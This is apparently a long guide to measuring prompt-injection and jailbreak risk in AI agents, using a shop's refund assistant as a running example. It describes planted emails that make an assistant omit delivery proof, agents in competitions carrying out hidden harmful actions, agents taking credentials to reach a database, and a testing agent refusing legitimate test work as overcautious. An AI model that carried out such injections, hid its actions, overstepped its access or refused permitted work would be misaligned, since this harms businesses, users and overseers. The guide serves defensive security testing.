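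Even that changed some of the results. PIGuard, a filter that screens text for injections, stopped every standard AgentDojo attack on every model tested. After six rounds, attacks got past it in 28.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against the same filter, though their testers could also see its confidence score and the set-ups differed in other ways. A success rate for the filter means little without a description of how hard the attacker tried.

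Under adaptive testing, several defences that limit what an agent can do, instead of trying to recognise hostile text, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of user request, at least on this budget. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, one of these defences. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed the most on four of the five models.

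### Designing an adaptive test

The shop's hunters could now plan an adaptive test of its approval queue, doing most of the work on the partial replica.

The hunters first state the goal as a harm, such as getting a request for a large refund into the queue with a summary that leaves out the courier's proof of delivery. This is a better goal than "make the model ignore its instructions", because a model can ignore an instruction without hurting anyone. The hunters give every test order a unique delivery number, and a program counts an attempt as a success if the number is missing from the summary. A person reads the remaining summaries, because the assistant could mention the delivery and then give reasons to discount it.

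The hunters should mix in some honest claims, because a defence that held up every claim would score perfectly on security but lead customers to complain. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard and another filter reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by between a quarter and a half.

The plan should next state the limit on effort. For the shop, this might be 300 attempts or one day of a tester's time, whichever is reached first, within the £500 already set for running the model. The plan should also name the testers or the program they use, since the Google DeepMind results depended heavily on the tester. A sensible limit reflects what the attack is worth to an attacker, since Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of practical security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

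It also helps to record the number of successes after, say, 50, 150 and 300 attempts. If the number is still climbing at the end, the result depends mostly on when the hunters stopped. If it levelled off early, more of the same effort probably wouldn't add much, although a different tester might still find something new.

Testers need feedback to adapt. A real customer would see only the assistant's reply and whether the refund arrived. The testers can also see the summary and any warning from a filter, so they learn more from each attempt. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' comparisons, letting the attacking agents read the target's reasoning raised the number of scenarios in which they succeeded from 27 to 39 out of 100. This extra access makes the test less realistic, but it saves time and covers the case of an attacker with inside knowledge. The report should state what the testers could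 see.

Testers should also be able to apply what they learn in one case to the next. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without saved strategies, it succeeded in 65 of 100 scenarios. When it could save each successful strategy for use in later scenarios, it succeeded in 95.

After each change to the defences, the hunters rerun the old attacks and then get a fresh budget to look for new ones. If the shop starts filling in the delivery record directly from its database, for example, the old emails will probably stop working, but a customer may still be able to influence another part of the summary. CAISI's study shows why the search for new attacks is necessary. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, and a team that had only rerun those attacks would have stopped testing at that point. The hunters also need to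 look for new attacks when a supplier retrains a model on attacks that testers have found.

The hunters also hold some tests back. They can develop an attack on 20 invented claims and measure it on 20 others, as CAISI did with its user tasks, to find out whether the attack works in general. To find out whether a repair works in general, they need a private set of attacks that they keep from the developers. If the reported attacks stop working but the private ones still succeed, the developers have probably fitted the repair to the reported wording. Once the developers have studied a private attack, the hunters have to replace it.

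### How findings become benchmark items, and why the items age

A good finding from an adaptive test can become a permanent test item. The hunters record the starting data, the user's request, the attack text and the check for success, so that anyone can rerun it.

Public benchmarks grow in the same way. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified version of AgentDojo, includes the new tasks from the hijacking study. The bulk theft tasks and most of the bug fixes have since been added to the original AgentDojo. The institute also removed some low-quality tasks. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a larger example, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which was built from the results of a red-teaming competition and has 4,700 curated entries.

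A test set starts to become outdated once it is published, because developers can train on the new items, tune filters to them or keep working on a model until it passes. This can happen quickly. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a 2026 public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In the competition, people had found at least one successful attack on every model.

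When old test attacks succeed less often, the model may have become better at resisting injections in general, or only at resisting those particular ones. Telling these explanations apart requires new attacks. The Google DeepMind results suggest that both are partly true, since the newest Gemini was far more resistant than the older ones, but attacks still succeeded against it in a third of the scenarios.

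CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) reports that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attack that beat a strong model is therefore more likely to remain useful for testing other models.

The attack text in a test item usually goes out of date first. The scenario around it can last for years, as AgentDojo's did. Both CAISI and Ma and colleagues kept its simulated settings and replaced the attacks. A scenario goes out of date when the application changes. If the shop raised its automatic refund limit from £100 to £200, a test that requires a £150 claim to reach the approval queue would start to fail for a reason unrelated to security.

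The shop should therefore keep two versions of each finding. The first contains the exact email that worked and serves as a regression test. The second contains the same false claim but leaves the attack text blank, so the hunters can write new text each time they test.

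## Counting successes and reporting the risk

Suppose the shop's hunters find an email that makes the assistant leave the courier's proof of delivery out of its summary. They send the same email again, and this time the summary includes the proof. Because the assistant's answers vary, this pair of results could come from an attack that works half the time or from one that works one time in twenty.

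A single success shows that the failure can happen, which may be enough for the owner to start a repair. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this using red teaming for an "existence proof". Estimating a success rate takes repeated runs. In one check in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of attacks on agents, the same agent went through 60 cases three times. The overall success rate was fairly stable, but the number of successes changed between runs in 14 of the 30 categories. The categories averaged only two cases each, so ranking them from one run would partly reflect chance.

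Success rates also vary between testers. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in which AI models attacked the same unchanging system. The weakest attacking model fully exploited it in 25% of runs and the strongest in 85%.

### Three ways to state a success rate

The hunters measure their email's success rate by running it 15 times on each of 20 invented claims that they didn't use while developing it. The proof of delivery goes missing in 27 of the 300 runs. One claim accounts for 12 of these successes, five others account for 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the remaining 14 produce none.

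The rate per attempt is 27 out of 300, or 9%. The rate per task is 6 out of 20, or 30%, where a claim is broken if any of its 15 runs succeeded. Both are correct, and "the attack success rate" alone could refer to either.

The rate per attacker is the chance that one person with k tries succeeds at least once. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are also independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

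1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. A customer who sent one email a week would reach 50 tries in less than a year.

Mixing these rates can make one attack look far better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The older method got one response to each harmful request, while the newer one got 392 and had a second model pick the most promising for judging. A method that works on 1% of tries would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

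They then sent 160 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model, without using any jailbreak method. They turned up the randomness of its answers and tried each request up to 50 times. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, although the two studies used slightly different judges. The shop's hunters therefore need a baseline with the same number of tries. When they run the 20 false claims 15 times each without the planted text, the proof goes missing in 3 of 300 runs, so the planted text accounts for most of the 9%.

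Even a careful disclosure can leave the rate of harmful responses unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) looks at the document that Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a harmful response at least once. The model had answered each prompt five times, but the document didn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so readers couldn't work out how often a user would have seen one.

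### What a clean result proves

If 300 independent runs produce no successes, the true rate could still be above zero. The usual way to express this is to find the highest rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time. That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, which gives the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this is about 1%. (Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.)

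If the true success rate is at the 1% bound, an attacker who gets the same 300 tries as the testers will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The same problem arises with any number of runs, because the bound and the attacker's chance come from the same equation. A test with no successful attacks therefore can't rule out a success rate at which an equally persistent attacker would probably get in.

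Ruling out lower rates at this standard soon takes thousands of runs. By Kaur's figures, it takes 299 clean runs to exclude a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Excluding 1% may be good enough for a misleading refund summary, but it probably isn't for an agent that can release patient records, and the owner may have to rely on a control that doesn't depend on the model.

Kaur doesn't dismiss clean results, and the arithmetic supports her. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14, which is substantial evidence. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same run barely changes the odds.

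The formula assumes that trials are independent and alike, and adaptive testing breaks that assumption. By Kaur's count, a tester who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. With n = 1, the upper bound is 95%. If the shop's hunters spend a day on the approval queue and find nothing, they can conclude from the statistics alone only that such a day would succeed less than 95% of the time. Reporting the day's 300 attempts as 300 clean trials would be a serious mistake. For a second trial, another tester has to start again without the first one's notes.

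Kaur recommends checking how informative a failed search is by running the same search on a system with a known weakness. The shop could build a copy of its assistant that omits delivery records whenever an email asks it to. If the hunters can't break that copy either, their failure against the real assistant means little. Kaur imagines a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed search then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the search also succeeds against 85% of safe systems, a failure only cuts the odds to two-thirds. The success rate against safe systems is hard to measure because it requires a system that everyone agrees is safe.

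### When tries are not independent

The formula for k tries assumes that every try has the same chance of success. The shop's results don't fit that assumption, because some claims are much easier to misrepresent than others. If each run had a 9% chance of success regardless of the claim, 15 tries would have broken about 76% of the claims, but they broke 30%.

The same effect explains why the average in CAISI's hijacking study rose only from 57% to 80% over 25 tries. If every task failed 57% of the time, the average would have reached about 82% after two tries and almost 100% after 25. Some tasks must therefore have almost never failed, while the others failed more than 57% of the time on average. For example, both averages would result if a fifth of the tasks never failed and the rest failed 71% of the time.

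Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation directly. They assume that each task has its own success rate and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. After many tries N, the expected share of broken tasks is approximately

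1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The parameter α controls how fast repeated tries pay off. With α = 0.2, for example, doubling the number of tries leaves 87% of the unbroken tasks still unbroken.

If the average success rate is still 2% but the rates for individual tasks follow a beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 9.8, an attacker with 50 tries at one randomly chosen task succeeds only about 31% of the time, compared with the earlier 64%.

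Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, using three jailbreak methods, two models and two automated judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the share of requests that 1,000 tries would break. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which put each request's observed rate into the formula for independent tries, was off by 12 points, mainly because it estimates a rate of zero for any request with no successes in 100 tries and so predicts that the next 900 tries will also fail.

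They also found that the better attack can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters in a request worked less often on the first try than text from a model trained to write attacks, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Both target models are now old and the attacks were jailbreaks, so the shop can't use the fitted values of α and β. It would have to estimate its own, and 20 claims is a small sample for that.

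The 31% figure overstates how much variation between tasks protects the shop, because a dishonest customer can choose what to claim. Someone who invents a new story for every email is in effect picking a new task at random each time, so the chance of success over 50 tries goes back up to 64%. Someone who learns which stories work has an even higher chance.

The same variation makes the 9% less certain than it would be if all 300 runs were independent. In that case, a standard 95% interval for 27 successes would be 6% to 13%. Statisticians correct for bunching with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per claim and ρ measures how similar the results are within a claim. In the shop's data ρ is about 0.46, so the design effect is about 7.5 and the 300 runs contain roughly as much information as 40 independent ones. Using 40 in place of 300 widens the interval to about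 3% to 22%. Kaur calls this kind of substitution a first approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final report.

Testing more claims would have narrowed the interval much faster than repeating the test on the same ones. Running the email once on each of 300 different claims would have used about the same resources and come much closer to 300 independent trials, although the hunters would have learned nothing about persistence on a single claim.

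### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The counts so far are accurate only if every recorded success is real. In the address-leak test, the assistant may paraphrase an address, so the hunters might use a model to judge the replies. Suppose the model flags 6% of 1,000 replies as leaks. Its sensitivity is 90% (it flags 90% of real leaks), and its specificity is 96% (it clears 96% of harmless replies).

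The flags are a mixture of real leaks and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.02 divided by 0.86, or about 2.3%. In whole replies:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
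|---|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Harmless replies | 39 | 938 | 977 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Nearly two-thirds of the flags are false, even though the judge classifies 96% of the replies correctly. Harmless replies are so common that a 4% error rate on them produces more flags than the leaks do.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a raw count can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate. With this judge, the count is too high when the true rate is below about 29% and too low when it is above that. A team that reports raw counts will therefore tend to overstate rare failures and understate common ones.

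The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from replies that people have labelled. Suppose the 96% specificity comes from 100 harmless replies, four of which the judge wrongly flagged. The true specificity could then plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 99%, and the corrected leak rate anywhere from zero to about 5.5%. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for this uncertainty, as well as a method for deciding which kind of reply to label more of. When successes are rare, most of the labels should go to harmless replies.

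With only 60 flags, it is easier for the shop to have a person read them all. That removes the false alarms and leaves about 21 confirmed leaks. The hunters then divide that count by the judge's sensitivity to account for the leaks it missed.

If the judge is poor, the correction can make the estimate worse. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 0.86 here, but at 0.2 the formula would multiply any error in the numerator by five. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the denominator along with the result and warns against measuring it on one system and reusing it for another. When a Mistral model judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. On those questions, using one calibration for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

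Even a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can misstate the difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Fiedler's case involved exam answers and this one is hypothetical, but the same problem could occur when the shop repairs its assistant. If the repair changes how the assistant words its replies, the judge's error rates may change too, so the hunters should label a new sample before they claim an improvement.

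### The competition results of March 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times. How vulnerable the models appear depends heavily on what the organisers count. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, but the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

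In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task, such as checking a user's email. Participants wrote text for one fixed place in the material the agent was reading, and could see its response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and hid it from the user.

Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for its final response. The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants submitted only about 68,000 of their attempts for judging, and nearly 13% of those succeeded, compared with 3% of all attempts.

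The success rates per attempt and per task can differ widely. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%. (The other four scenarios belonged to a trial round.) If the roughly 12,000 attempts had been spread evenly, each with the same 0.5% chance, participants should have broken about four-fifths of the scenarios, but the successes were bunched, as in the shop's test.

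When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, some failed against the same model they had worked on before. The competition had tried each attack only once per model, so its list of successes includes some attacks that worked by luck and probably omits some that would have worked on a second try.

None of these rates measures how often the shop's own assistant would fail. Some of the competition's conditions made attacks easier than they would be in the shop. Participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a customer would have to guess both. The organisers also asked suppliers to switch off their filters, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that may help them resist attacks.

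Other conditions lowered the rates. The total includes attempts by beginners, and participants had to succeed in one message. A dishonest customer could build up a story over several emails and might not care whether the assistant hid anything. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-message attacks. That seems too strong for any particular application, since a skilled attacker may do much better than the average participant.

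The average also depends on how participants spent their time. They chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a small group produced a large share of the successes. For agents that use tools, the paper gives a rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were many attempts, but it doesn't account for how the rate might have differed if a few different experts had entered.

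Even if a success rate did transfer, estimating the risk would also require knowing how many competent attacks the agent receives. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), an article by the lead author on Gray Swan's website, argues that 0.5% is a serious rate because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the rate applies only to hostile inputs written with some care. If an agent reads 5,000 emails a day and two of them are competent attacks, a 0.5% rate means one success every hundred days on average. If all 5,000 are competent attacks, it means 25 a day. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring tools, so it has a commercial interest in the larger number.

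### A sample finding

When the hunters write up the approval-queue attack, they should report its severity separately from its success rate. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) scores the worst action in each run from 0 to 10. It reports the average score and the share of runs that scored at least 8 alongside the success rate and its interval. The shop's attack has only one outcome, so a short description of its severity is enough.

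The hunters also shouldn't convert the rate into a yearly loss in the finding. They can estimate that if ten customers each sent this email once, about one misleading summary would reach the queue, but they don't know how many customers would try or how often staff would approve the refund.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Harm | A false claim for a refund of more than £100 reaches staff with a summary that leaves out the courier's proof of delivery. |
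| Conditions | A customer with an ordinary account sends one email containing planted text. The hunters used the partial replica, with the shop's current model and prompt and no injection filter. |
| Rate per attempt | 27 of 300 runs, or 9% (95% interval about 3% to 22%, allowing for bunching by claim). Without the planted text, 3 of 300 runs, or 1%. |
| Rate per task | 6 of 20 claims within 15 tries each, or 30% (95% interval 15% to 52%). |
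| How the hunters counted | A program looked for the delivery number, and a person read all 600 summaries. |
| Effort spent | One tester developed the email in a day, using 212 attempts on 20 other claims. Running the model cost £85, including the 600 measured runs. The tester could read the summaries, which a customer can't. |
| Severity | Medium. One success could cost the shop the price of an order, and the customer could try again. It exposes no personal data. |
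| Not tested | Whether staff would notice the omission or approve the refund; the full copy; text in photos or delivery instructions; a story told over several emails; an automated search for better wording; a second tester starting afresh. |

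## Dividing the work between tools and people

For the approval-queue finding, a tester thought of the harm and wrote the email, a program checked 600 summaries for the delivery number, and a person then read all the summaries. The shop could have given more of this work to tools, which can vary and repeat an attack far faster than a person and are getting better at inventing new attacks. Tools are less reliable at deciding what counts as harm or whether an ambiguous reply is dangerous. Their benefit to a skilled tester is also less certain than the published success rates suggest.

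### How PyRIT works

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, a free toolkit for automating attacks, when it had more products than it could test by hand. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six parts that testers can combine, replace or leave out. The shop's hunters could use them on the approval queue like this:

| Part | What it does | In the shop's test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Delivers each input and collects the response. It can be a model, but also an email or web page that the application will read. | The partial replica's inbox |
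| Dataset | Supplies the starting inputs, including templates with a gap for the tester's goal | Twenty false claims about parcels |
| Converter | Changes an input before delivery, for example by rewording, translating or encoding it | The same claim in Polish |
| Orchestrator | Carries out the strategy by deciding what to send next | Reads the summary and has a model revise the email |
| Scorer | Judges the response, using a fixed rule or a model | Looks for the delivery number |
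| Memory | Records each input before and after conversion, along with the response | Shows which exact email worked |

Because the parts are separate, the hunters can change one and keep the others. To test photos, they would add a converter that places text on an image. If they later found a better judge, they could use it to score the stored replies without rerunning the tests. The record is especially useful when the converter is a model, since it may convert the same text differently each time.

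A strategy can be as simple as sending a list of inputs once, or it can use half a dozen models to write and revise a long conversation. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated one strategy on Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password. GPT-4o wrote the messages, revised its approach based on the replies, and extracted the passwords for the first four of ten levels. Success was easy to recognise because a reply either revealed the password or didn't, but a misleading summary of a refund claim can be much harder to score.

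Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT has helped Microsoft find serious vulnerabilities faster and cover more kinds of risk, though they don't measure the difference. They also warn against using it to take people out of the process.

### Letting an agent choose the tests

With PyRIT, a tester still has to choose the attacks, set their options and write the code that connects them. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) make a similar complaint about Garak, NVIDIA's scanner for language models, and Promptfoo, which runs tests from configuration files. Their company, Dreadnode, has built an agent that does this work when given a goal in ordinary language.

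The agent chooses from more than 45 attack strategies and 450 ways of changing an input, and selects a judge. It then writes a script, runs it and summarises the results. If the tester asks for a different strategy, the agent keeps the same target and goal. Other testers can inspect and rerun the script.

In a study that Dheekonda and colleagues published in May 2026, the agent tested Llama Scout, a Meta model that uses 17 billion of its parameters at a time. An operator gave the agent 68 goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware or a biased job advertisement. The agent used three strategies that revise their messages based on the model's replies, and tried them both with no disguise and with four ways of disguising a request. In about three hours, it carried out 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials, with a reported success rate of about 85%.

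The speed of one trial every 1.4 seconds is impressive, and the operator wrote no code. The success rate is more doubtful. It matches 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks, but the study also lists the outcomes as 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 findings came from attacks that the study counts as refusals, and the study rates exactly 152 findings as low in severity. The full jailbreak rate of 59.5% is a safer figure to quote, though each attack had about 11 trials on average in which to succeed.

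Dheekonda and colleagues also report success rates of 100%, 100% and 96% for the three strategies. Their overall rate is lower than all three, which can't happen if the rates measure the same thing. The breakdown by strategy may count goals instead of attacks.

One model both wrote the attacks and judged the results. The paper reports no error rate for that judge, so readers can't correct the count for its mistakes. Dreadnode's software lets a person overrule a verdict, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can exaggerate severity.

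The study also covers only a small part of the work that the agent is meant to do:

- Llama Scout dates from April 2025. Help Net Security points out that success against a mid-size open model says little about the strongest current systems.
- The test used three of the 45 strategies and two broad categories of harm. Dheekonda and colleagues expect a comprehensive assessment to take days.
- The target was a model on its own. The study therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have found the shop's faulty order lookup.
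- Nobody timed experts doing the same work, so the paper's claim to have reduced weeks to hours rests on the company's experience.

The agent can also refuse to prepare legitimate tests. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that this had sometimes happened because the underlying model took the tester's goal to be harmful. Models with strong safety training often refuse to write attacks about subjects such as self-harm or chemical weapons, so the agent's coverage may have gaps on the most dangerous subjects. Because of these refusals, the study used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to write and judge the attacks. A team should record each refusal as a test that didn't happen, because a summary that lists only successful attacks could make the gap look like a good result.

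### Automated and manual attempts on a public platform

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Dreadnode study, appears to show that automation makes testers more successful. It used data from Crucible, the company's public practice site, where 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. One type of challenge was to get a chatbot to reveal a secret string.

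Mulla and colleagues counted each combination of a user and a challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the cases where they automated at least some of their attempts, compared with 47.6% of those where they worked entirely by hand.

The paper applies its 5.2% automation figure to users in one place and to attacks in another. The figure is a share of cases, each being one user trying one challenge. Users tried 3.96 challenges each on average, which makes about 6,630 cases, and automation played a part in 347 of them. The main comparison depends on only those 347 cases.

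The paper also gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But 868 automated sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, almost twice the total in the data. If the averages are per case instead, they add up to about 214,200 attempts, which almost exactly matches the total. If so, users who automated made 59 times as many attempts at a challenge as those who didn't, and made 680 attempts for each challenge they solved, compared with 17 for the others.

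The study compares a great deal of automated effort with very little manual effort. A user who sent two messages and lost interest counts as a manual failure, which was made more likely by the first step in sorting the data, because it labelled every session of ten or fewer requests as manual. This imbalance doesn't make automation useless, since making more attempts may be exactly what a tool is for.

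The users also chose their own methods. People who write scripts to attack a chatbot probably know more about such attacks than the average user, and are probably more determined. If they would have solved the same 69.5% of their challenges by hand, given enough time, the scripts only made them faster. Mulla and colleagues report no adjustment for skill, so we can't rule this out from the data.

Differences in difficulty are a less convincing explanation. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of those comparisons involve only a few people. Users may even have automated more often on the harder challenges, because they often solve an easy one before a script is worth writing. This probably helps explain why successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated users took 11.6.

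Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising ideas and use automation to explore them, but their figures don't show an advantage for this combination. Users who mixed the two methods solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Selection could again explain the gap, since some users may have turned to a script only after failing by hand.

Two of the paper's examples are a better argument for using both tools and people. In one, an automated session got protected data out of a database assistant on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In the other, a person got a secret from a chatbot in 12 messages by turning the request into a guessing game. To measure how much a tool adds, researchers would have to assign it at random to testers of similar skill and give everyone the same amount of time.

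### Chaining weaknesses

People still have an advantage in finding routes that nobody has described before, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Microsoft's testers wrote the prompts by hand in the attack that ended with a script extracting private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute its success to considering the system as a whole. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people also did better than an automated search, but hundreds of them were competing.

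Dheekonda, who has a commercial reason to favour the agent, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at finding new chains of weaknesses, at long and subtle reasoning, at deception that depends on context, and on kinds of system with little history of attacks. This is his professional judgement, and he has not run a formal comparison.

Newer results suggest that the advantage is shrinking. The Google DeepMind experiment with groups of agents showed that testing tools improve when the models inside them do. In Anthropic's accidental intrusions, agents carried out a simple chain by taking credentials from one system and using them to reach a database. But people didn't attempt the DeepMind scenarios for comparison, and the researchers had already defined the goals and written the success checks. In the shop's case, an agent would have to work out for itself that a note about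 a customer could influence a refund weeks later.

The shop can reasonably let an agent look for chains in the sealed copy of its system, as long as a person looks for them too. The person should start from the map, without seeing the agent's results, so that the two searches are less likely to miss the same things.

### Choosing harms and deciding severity

An automated tool can suggest harms from a list. Dreadnode's agent sorts its findings into 15 categories, including leaked credentials, biased content and misuse of tools. It sets severity from the category and the judge's score, so a response in the "harmful content" category that scores at least 0.9 is automatically rated critical. This is useful for ranking several hundred findings, but the formula doesn't account for the shop's £100 limit or whether staff read the summaries carefully, both of which affect the damage.

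The Llama Scout study produced 232 critical findings. Help Net Security warns that people can easily mistake a dashboard full of such results for security. Someone still has to decide which findings to repair, which to accept and which are errors by the judge. People are also better placed to notice kinds of harm that aren't on the list, as Microsoft's testers did when they suspected that a persuasive model could run phone scams.

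People don't necessarily do this work well, and some do it almost as mechanically as a program would. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. The interviewees included company testers, contractors, engineers, product managers and university researchers. One interviewee's team tested a social media bot against assigned keywords and discussed nothing beyond them. Another interviewee, who helped test a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms.

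Others were free to find serious problems but met resistance when they did. One tester said that managers ordered his or her team to stop after it broke into the systems behind a weather application. Another said that his boss hinted they should let the defenders win. Testing usually came near the end of development, when a serious finding could delay the product. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were often vague, and few testers had used any research on users. The shop's written list of harms, agreed with the owner before testing, would give its hunters a better starting point.

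Ren and colleagues also found widespread distrust of automated tools. Of 15 testers, 11 had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on them, and interviewees called them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester, however, used ChatGPT to rewrite a single piece of misinformation in many ways, and his whole team then adopted the method. This fits the other evidence that tools are good at producing variants. The interviews didn't measure how well the tools worked. More than half of the interviewees also had less than a year of experience, and the study came out before the Llama Scout agent.

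### Judging results that need human knowledge

Automated judges work well when the answer is fairly obvious. Bullwinkel and colleagues trust them to recognise hate speech or sexually explicit text, for example, but report four kinds of case that still need people.

The first is specialist knowledge. In several operations, Microsoft's testers couldn't tell whether a response was dangerous and couldn't rely on a model to assess it. They brought in specialists, as they recommend for fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. A judge without the relevant knowledge could miss that a convincing recipe for a dangerous chemical is wrong, or that calm medical advice is deadly.

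Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, although their safety training was only in English. The models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume that this would hold for languages with less training data. Translating an English test also doesn't show what people in another country would consider harmful, so the team needs someone who knows the place as well as the language.

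Conversations with distressed users are even harder, because the harm may depend on tone and on what the person said several messages earlier. Microsoft's testers have played users who had lost someone close to them, wanted mental health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. The company is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe each situation, give examples of acceptable and risky responses, and explain the possible effects on the user.

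Even specialists may not predict how people will react to a machine. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on an AI therapy product for which psychologists had supplied standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but the developers learned from users that receiving them from an AI was often confusing or unsatisfying, and the team had to shorten them.

Finally, a new kind of harm has no established scoring rule for a judge to follow. People have to look at examples and decide what to count before anyone can automate the scoring. Microsoft took a similar approach when testing an image generator for gender bias. The team chose what to compare and wrote prompts that mentioned a secretary and a boss without giving their genders. They then generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people in them by hand.

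### What happens when people test with AI help

Most teams will combine tools and people, so it matters how people behave when a tool makes suggestions. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (September 2026) tested this on a chatbot that recommends products, much like the shop's assistant. In one example, a customer asks which supplements her mother could take in place of medicine she can't afford.

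The testers were 71 students from one university course, most of whom had no red-teaming experience. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures with AI help and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the help first. The help came from three agents, which suggested messages, flagged possible failures and drafted a report. The student could accept, change or ignore what they produced.

With help from the agents, the average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and 35 found nothing in either condition. Each student also used more attack strategies, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5, but the agents added no new kind of attack, because the students as a group had already tried every strategy without help.

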